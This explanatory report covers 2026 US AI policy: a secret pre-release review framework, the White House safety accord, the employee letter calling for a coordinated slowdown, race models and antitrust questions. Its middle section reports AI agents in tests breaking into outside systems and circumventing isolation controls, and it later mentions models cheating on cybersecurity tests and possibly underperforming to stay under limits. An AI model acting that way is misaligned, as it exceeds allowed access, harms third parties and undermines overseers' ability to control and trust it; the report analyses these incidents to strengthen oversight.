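The government now sees some of the most capable closed models before the public does and learns who wants to use them. Court documents from October list 28 records, almost all of them emails, in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. The records date from 25 June to 17 September, so the process was in regular use. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), officials drew these partners from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted.

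This visibility comes late in a model's development. If companies submit only versions that are nearly ready for release, they may by then have used the model internally for months. Neither the order nor the reported framework requires companies to give notice of training runs, as Biden's reporting duty did, or to report incidents, as the state laws do.

The framework may limit internal deployment. Axios reported that during the 30-day review, models must stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use the model while the government examines it. That would go further than any American state law. But the order calls for protection against insiders while the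 government has access, so the limits could also be meant for government employees.

A review that delays every leading developer equally could ease the pressure to release early, but in June the burden was very uneven. Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 for 19 days, while OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5.

### What secrecy cost

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A company that knew the NSA's benchmark could train its model to score just below the threshold, and thieves could use a published list of trusted partners to decide where to look for access. Those reasons do not explain why the public cannot know how the framework defines a covered model or whether a company can appeal.

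In August a White House official implied that the framework was unclassified but said that the government would not "broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Later that month officials released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October they refused to release the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, because disclosure could, they said, cause "grave damage to national security". When asked for the framework's legal authority, they identified a draft executive order from May, which they also withheld.

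This secrecy harms smaller developers most directly. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing could struggle to decide whether to take part, since they would not know what they were agreeing to. Developers of open models told Nolan that they were unsure whether they could submit their models. Their exclusion spares them a review and may help them catch up, but customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) similarly argues that the secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules. Excluding open models also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington.

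Allied governments also face uncertainty about access to models. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Foreign competitors quickly used the June withdrawal in their advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as free of borders, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. The letter was too recent for either company to have built a model in response, but both could use it as a selling point. A European bank that adopted Fable 5 on its first day would have lost access three days later, and it would still have no published rule for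 judging whether the same could happen with the next model.

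## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the White House accord

In the summer and early autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests. The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and an Australian government website. No federal AI rule required the companies to report the break-ins. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, and a new White House task force then told developers to report incidents promptly. The accord has no legal force, but the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under its power over deceptive business practices.

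### Who noticed the break-ins

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had detected and contained the intrusion itself and told the police before it knew who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers saw this as the first real case of a loss of control that researchers had long feared.

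The models were taking a routine test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes earlier trouble with its agents, including unexpected behaviour in May and an outage of an internal system in early July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. The company did investigate, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its own role only when it contacted Hugging Face afterwards.

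Much of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, so the government's voluntary pre-release testing would probably have missed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the model. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had reached that level.

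Other disclosures followed. The table is based mainly on ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Anthropic's fourth case comes from *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

| Company | What its agents entered | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, in July | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI identified itself five days later |
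| OpenAI | An Australian website for Medicare statistics, on 18 June | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it after a call with Sam Altman |
| OpenAI | Websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau (public information only) | OpenAI disclosed it after reviewing its agents' behaviour |
| Anthropic | Outside systems, in four cases | Anthropic disclosed three cases, then a fourth |
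| Google | Three companies, in May | Google confirmed it after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| Meta | One company | Meta disclosed it about a week after Anthropic's first disclosure |

Some of these incidents were much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said its agents had used the American government websites in unexpected ways, but it found no sign that the agents had compromised the sites. On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The Australian site held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, but Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, which became public more than a month after it happened.

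Information about the break-ins often came first from a victim, a newspaper or an outside lab rather than from the developer. The same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests at Google and Meta. It said that Meta's incident involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Google's agents had broken into three companies in May. If anyone had noticed and reported that promptly, other developers might have checked their own tests sooner.

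The disclosures did lead OpenAI to slow down. The day after it revealed the contact with American government websites, it announced a pause in training its most advanced models. It later delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns.

### What governments had a right to know

The reporting duty Biden imposed had ended in January 2025, and the June 2026 order asked companies for early access to models but not for incident reports. A developer that lost control of its agents could therefore stay silent without violating any federal AI rule.

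California's law, the only one of the three state laws in force, probably required a report on such a break-in only if the agents had deceived their developer. OpenAI wrote that its models "circumvented controls" meant to isolate them from the internet. Whether that amounts to deception is debatable.

OpenAI notified the European Union of the Hugging Face incident. The EU had the best claim to be told, although there were doubts about whether the AI Act covers tests.

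Governments were also among the victims, but Albanese's complaint shows that even this did not guarantee them early notice. An early report would mainly have benefited other organisations, because a hospital or an electricity company cannot prepare for a kind of failure it has never heard of.

### The accord's four commitments

Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord covers today's models. It is about a page long, plus signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which calls for "four layers of controls and audits":

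- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
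- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- **Board review.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company and Elon Musk for xAI. The other signatories were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). By December, lists of the participating companies named SpaceX, which Musk also runs, in place of xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although it develops frontier models and had agreed in May to let CAISI test them. Neither did Amazon or any Chinese developer.

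The accord improves on the summer's voluntary framework by covering training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that a company never releases. The Hugging Face incident suggests why the second and fourth commitments could help. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacks. When executives dismiss a warning, a team that reports to independent directors can take it to those directors.

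The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open whether its measures should eventually become law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

After the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He announced a task force instead on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. The vice chairs are defence undersecretary Emil Michael and two other officials, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson.

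The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

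That same week, the group's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", inadequate fixes or a failure to take responsibility. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord.

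If companies use the reporting system, the government will get the kind of information it lacked in July. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so a developer that reports late will not break any new ones. The public warning also did not say how late a report must be to count as delayed. By contrast, the European code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and New York's law will allow 72 hours for the incidents it covers.

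On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first deadlines for the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

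Under these dates, a company could hire an auditor in December to check its controls but not finish the minimum standards for those controls until the end of January. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting, the companies and officials had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

### How much the audits would reveal

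Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. Companies also hire and pay the accountants who check their books, but American law restricts what other work those accountants may do for them, and a federal oversight board inspects the firms that audit public companies. The accord calls for an "independent" auditor without defining the term, so a firm that earned most of its income from one developer might still qualify.

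The December deadline also left the companies only four weeks to find auditors, and few firms had experience in the field. A developer might hire a company that already runs its safety tests. That company would know the models well, but it could end up assessing its own work. The incidents in tests that Irregular ran show that an outside evaluator can be involved in the failure an auditor needs to investigate.

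The published commitments do not specify what the auditor may see. A company could say it had hired an auditor on time whether it opened its logs, source code and unreleased models or provided only a set of policies and a few hours of interviews. Illinois is stricter. Mintz (2026) describes it as the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier models, and its auditors can see unredacted documents.

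The audit is also narrow in scope. The auditor must assess whether the controls work as the company intended, so it could approve controls that meet that test but do too little.

The findings go to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to publish them or send them to the government. Suppose an auditor discovers in March 2027 that a developer's agents escaped from a test in January and that the monitoring system took three weeks to detect it. The auditor would tell the directors, who should make the company fix the system. The task force would learn of the escape only if the company chose to report it, and the public might never find out. Under the Illinois law, at least a summary of the audit would become public.

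Nobody has announced a penalty for missing a deadline, and auditors have no date by which they must finish their work. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December and not having it start work until the following summer. The government can still apply informal pressure, and after the export-control letter to Anthropic in June, a company that ignores the task force might fear similar treatment. But officials have not said that they would use other powers to enforce the accord, and pressure applied at their discretion is a poor substitute for a known penalty.

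The accord mainly gives a company's own directors a better view of the company. This has some value, because directors can overrule an executive who wants to hurry. For the government, the promised reporting system matters more than the audits.

### The case for quick promises and the case for law

The best argument for the accord is its speed. Trump and the companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the first deadlines fall three months later, a year before the Illinois audit rules begin. Congress could hardly have moved that fast. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, House Speaker Mike Johnson, who joined the executives at the White House, said that technological change had made the House's earlier work on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

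A joint promise also reduces the competitive problem that undermines promises by a single company, because each signatory accepts the burden of an audit knowing that its main rivals have promised the same. Lawmakers could also learn from the audits which methods work before writing them into law. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce AI's risks. The accord does little about any of these. It lets companies train and release models as fast as before, provided they monitor them. It also relies on companies to keep a promise after the pressure has passed, and in February Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause development.

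Critics can also point to Trump's relationship with the people he asked to police themselves. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. That does not prove the donation affected the terms of the agreement, but because the agreement is voluntary, outsiders have no hearings, public comments or court review to help them find out whether it did.

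Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The plan depends on outside auditors, but he told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. David Sacks, who still advises him on AI, treated the accord as a success that Trump deserved credit for, but Amodei stressed how much remained to be done. The public seems closer to Amodei's view. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

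The accord does not stop Congress or the states from passing laws. It would replace law only if politicians decided it was enough, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation after signing the accord. The reasonable course would be to use the audits now and pass laws to cover what the accord leaves out, above all who sees the results and what happens to companies that do not comply.

### How a public promise can become enforceable

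The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and to affect their decisions. The commission does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone.

A voluntary promise can become enforceable through a deception case. Suppose a developer advertises in 2027 that an independent auditor has checked its safety controls, and a hospital buys its model partly for that reason. If no auditor has checked them, the commission can bring a case. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but such cases often end in an order that binds the company for many years, and violating the order can be expensive. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle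 charges of violating it.

The accord would be hard to enforce this way. A company that promised only to "aim" to hold a meeting has not lied if the meeting never happens. A sincere promise also doesn't become false because the company later changes its mind, although continuing to advertise it would be risky. The commission would have a stronger case against a specific claim to customers, such as a statement that every model has passed an outside audit, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such claims vague.

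Deception law protects people whom a company misleads, and OpenAI had not misled Hugging Face. The ban on unfair practices may fit careless testing better. It covers practices that cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. The commission would still have to show that some of those injured were consumers.

The commission's inquiry began in the summer, before the accord. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had said that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and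 changes to how it designs its models.

The commission had already ordered seven AI companies in September 2025 to answer questions about their consumer chatbots and the chatbots' effects on children, according to the law firm Akin (2025). It used section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any particular company of wrongdoing. The 2026 subpoenas, by contrast, are part of an investigation that could end in a lawsuit.

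A subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents that the accord lets it withhold. The commission may therefore learn more about the break-ins than the task force does, although the commission's staff are looking for violations of consumer law and may not ask the questions a safety engineer would. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with the misuse of AI, but not the commission. The commission's inquiry continued, and it publicly confirmed the inquiry two weeks later.

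Private lawsuits could also expose what happened. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law, and they cite the state's frontier AI law to argue that its models' autonomy does not excuse the company. If a judge lets the case proceed, OpenAI may have to give the plaintiffs internal records about what it knew in May and June.

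## The July 2026 call for a way to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Several of their employers say that no company can safely slow down alone, and a simple mathematical model of a race partly supports this claim. A joint slowdown would require ways to measure how fast AI is advancing and to check that every developer, including those in China, keeps to the agreed pace.

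### The letter and its signatories

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They want the government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, or limiting the inputs that make them grow.

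Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Willison later counted 1,324 names.

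Support varied between companies. Figures that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, suggest that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. Elon Musk's xAI was missing. The shares are small, so the letter is better evidence of senior researchers' views than of most employees' views.

OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

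The cautious wording let people with different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes developers must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticized the letter for understating the danger. He doubts "security measures" would help against machines that can improve themselves.

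### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

Anthropic had made a conditional offer to slow down in a June essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that design and build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's expectation that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

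According to Anthropic, a company that paused alone would only change which company was ahead. Appealing to every company at once has not worked either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

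A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity" in the paper) measures how much the team minds losing. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then wins, and its safety level is

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1,

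where Δ (delta) is its lead in capability over the second team. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

The leader would like to be more careful, but the second team would take advantage of it. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from letting the leader win. If the second team cuts its own safety to just under 0.4, it finishes first and can expect almost 0.4, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the second team. Overtaking would then require a safety level below 0.2, which is worth less than 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try.

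A bigger lead or less enmity therefore allows more safety. If the lead doubled to 0.4, the leader's safety would rise to 0.8. If enmity rose to 1 while the lead stayed at 0.2, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

The paper also covers races in which teams know less. It assumes each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). The higher µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than skipping precautions. The table shows the overall chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

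| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can only guess whether cutting precautions would change the result, but cutting them would certainly make its AI more dangerous if it won. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a much stronger reason to cut precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, mainly the weak teams take that risk, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too.

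In this model, ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge. But when enmity is low and skipping precautions gives a large advantage, sharing information can be safer than each team knowing only its own position, as the second row shows. The model therefore gives governments a reason to collect some progress reports in confidence, since rivals would learn from published reports how close the race is, but it does not justify keeping everything secret.

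### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Real teams have only a rough idea of each other's progress, may dislike some rivals more than others, and cannot know exactly how safe their own work is. They also adjust to each other over time, whereas the model shows only the final result.

Other assumptions probably make the race look worse than it is. The model has one race, with one winner and one possible disaster, while real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from failures that stop short of catastrophe. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, but real customers may pay more for a reliable product. The model also has no government that could punish a team for skipping precautions. Its percentages illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

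Some experimental evidence supports the basic idea. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players raced for at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

Anthropic's behaviour late in 2026 fits the model too. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before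 using a new model to improve later ones. A company near the front can evidently manage a short delay by itself, but six weeks is much shorter than the pause safety research would need to catch up, and Amodei still wants other companies to delay too.

### What a government would have to measure

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, because advanced chips are expensive physical objects and companies already track how they use them. Biden's reporting requirement, the state laws and the EU's AI Act all set thresholds based on it.

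The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, training techniques differ in how much capability they produce per unit of computing. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The company's most powerful models may have used more.

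A cluster of 100,000 chips would need only about a month to perform 10^26 operations if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A government that watched only for the very largest training runs could miss a frontier model.

Pachocki had proposed a different measure in November. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, and its "loss" is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

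Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that a limit based on loss alone would work badly, because loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well (reinforcement learning). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his figures for OpenAI's models on a scale that combines many capability tests. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. A limit set between those two loss values would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

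Such a limit could also change how companies train their models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score for the finished model with tests of whether it can evade safety monitors and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

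Capability scores are harder to trust than they used to be. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities models need for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on cybersecurity cheated at least some of the time. A company that wanted to stay under a limit would also have a reason to train its model to do badly on the test.

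The share of research that AI does may be the most important number, because the signatories' main fear is that AI will take over its own development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share, along with figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so a regulator would want someone else to repeat it.

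### Whether anyone could verify a slowdown

Critics doubt that a company's rivals or a foreign government could ever be sure the company had slowed down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. It proposes limiting how much of its computing power a company uses to make models more capable, rather than how much it owns.

Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, and what code and data it used. It would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not, such as serving customers. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had put in the second group. An outside auditor would check all this. In the proposal's example, pacing cuts the share of computing that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20%.

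They concede that a company determined to cheat could get around this basic version by renting chips elsewhere and leaving them out of the log, or by labeling capabilities research as safety research. They believe that with further safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%, which would still be a large cut from 66%.

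Even an honest company may struggle to label its work as safety or capabilities, because a better method for training a safe model may also produce a more capable one. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, though they accept that this would sometimes restrict harmless research. The simplest rule would count everything a company does as capabilities work, but it would leave no room for the safety work that a slowdown is meant to allow.

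Outsiders could also work inside the companies. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would be harder to fool than an auditor who sees only a spreadsheet, and they could watch for a model the company put to work too early. Neither the auditing scheme nor the embedded evaluators have been tested in a real slowdown, when a company could gain billions of dollars by cheating. Auditors could at least rely on courts, subpoenas and whistleblowers within one country, but not between rival countries.

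### Whether China would catch up

Many American companies and officials fear that slowing down would let Chinese developers take the lead. The race model supports this fear if the Americans slow down alone. If a slowdown cuts the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2, because it can take fewer precautions without being overtaken.

How long the United States could delay without losing its lead depends on how far behind China is. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, so the United States would probably have kept its lead after a delay of a few weeks but might have lost it after a year. China has a larger disadvantage in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity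 of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

Kaplan's disclosure makes that disadvantage less reassuring. If companies can train frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, a country with far fewer chips can still build them. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that this is bad news for most proposed international agreements, which rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Better training methods would eventually let smaller, unmonitored clusters do the same work.

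On the other hand, part of China's progress may depend on America's. If Chinese developers copy abilities from American models, as Anthropic has alleged, they would have less to copy during a slowdown. But they could still use the time to improve their own methods.

The signatories answer that the effort should be international from the start. Nolan reports that some experts suggest a deal like those on nuclear arms, with inspections and limits on both sides. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because inspectors can count missiles, but a training run looks much like other work in a data centre. Continuing to race has dangers too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for safety research, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research, and encourage secrecy. A government afraid of losing might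 even accept a risk of more than 10% that humans lose control.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It would not itself limit the pace of development, but it could be a starting point, because countries would need much the same disclosure and checks to enforce a limit.

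### Investors and market leaders

Another objection is that too much money depends on rapid progress. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. A sudden halt could therefore hurt even people who don't use chatbots.

Companies can keep selling their existing products under pacing. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that slows down uses 51% of its computing power to serve customers. Anthropic's delay did not affect any product on sale. But investors have also paid for models that do not exist yet, and a six-week delay at one company is little evidence of how they would react to a long slowdown across the industry.

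Some critics suspect the companies' motives. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists accusations of regulatory capture and virtue signalling, and the complaint that the companies could simply stop. In September, after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might gain from a rule that kept all the competitors in their current places.

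Whether Anthropic would gain from a slowdown depends on the kind of rule adopted. A ceiling on capabilities would stop the leader first and let the others catch up, while requiring every company to cut research by the same proportion would preserve the leader's advantage. Altman and Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, responded favourably to Amodei's essay, which suggests that they did not see it mainly as a trick to keep them behind.

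Karpf's deeper objection is to letting the industry regulate itself. The July letter partly addresses this by asking for the government's help, but others have been willing to let companies act before the government does. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws urged developers to work together to pace AI development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Companies that followed this advice without a law to protect them could face antitrust lawsuits.

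## Whether competing AI companies may lawfully agree to slow down

American antitrust law bans many agreements between competitors, and Congress has not exempted those meant to make AI safer. Companies that agreed to slow down together could face lawsuits from the federal government, the states and their own customers. Four subscribers have sued over an alleged agreement of this kind, but no court has ruled on such an agreement. The government could protect the companies in several ways, but the quickest would give them the least protection.

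### A sample agreement

Suppose three frontier developers sign a contract in January 2027. Each promises not to train a model past a stated score on a set of capability tests until an outside laboratory confirms that its current model does not evade human oversight. A company that breaks the promise must pay the other two a penalty. They sign because, as the July letter argued, none of them thinks it can safely slow down alone.

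Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must therefore prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

The signed contract settles the first point, whether there is an agreement. If each developer had decided independently to slow down, as Anthropic did in November 2026, there would be no agreement and little legal risk. Courts also don't find an agreement when companies merely watch and imitate each other. But an agreement can be unwritten, and it can be made in public.

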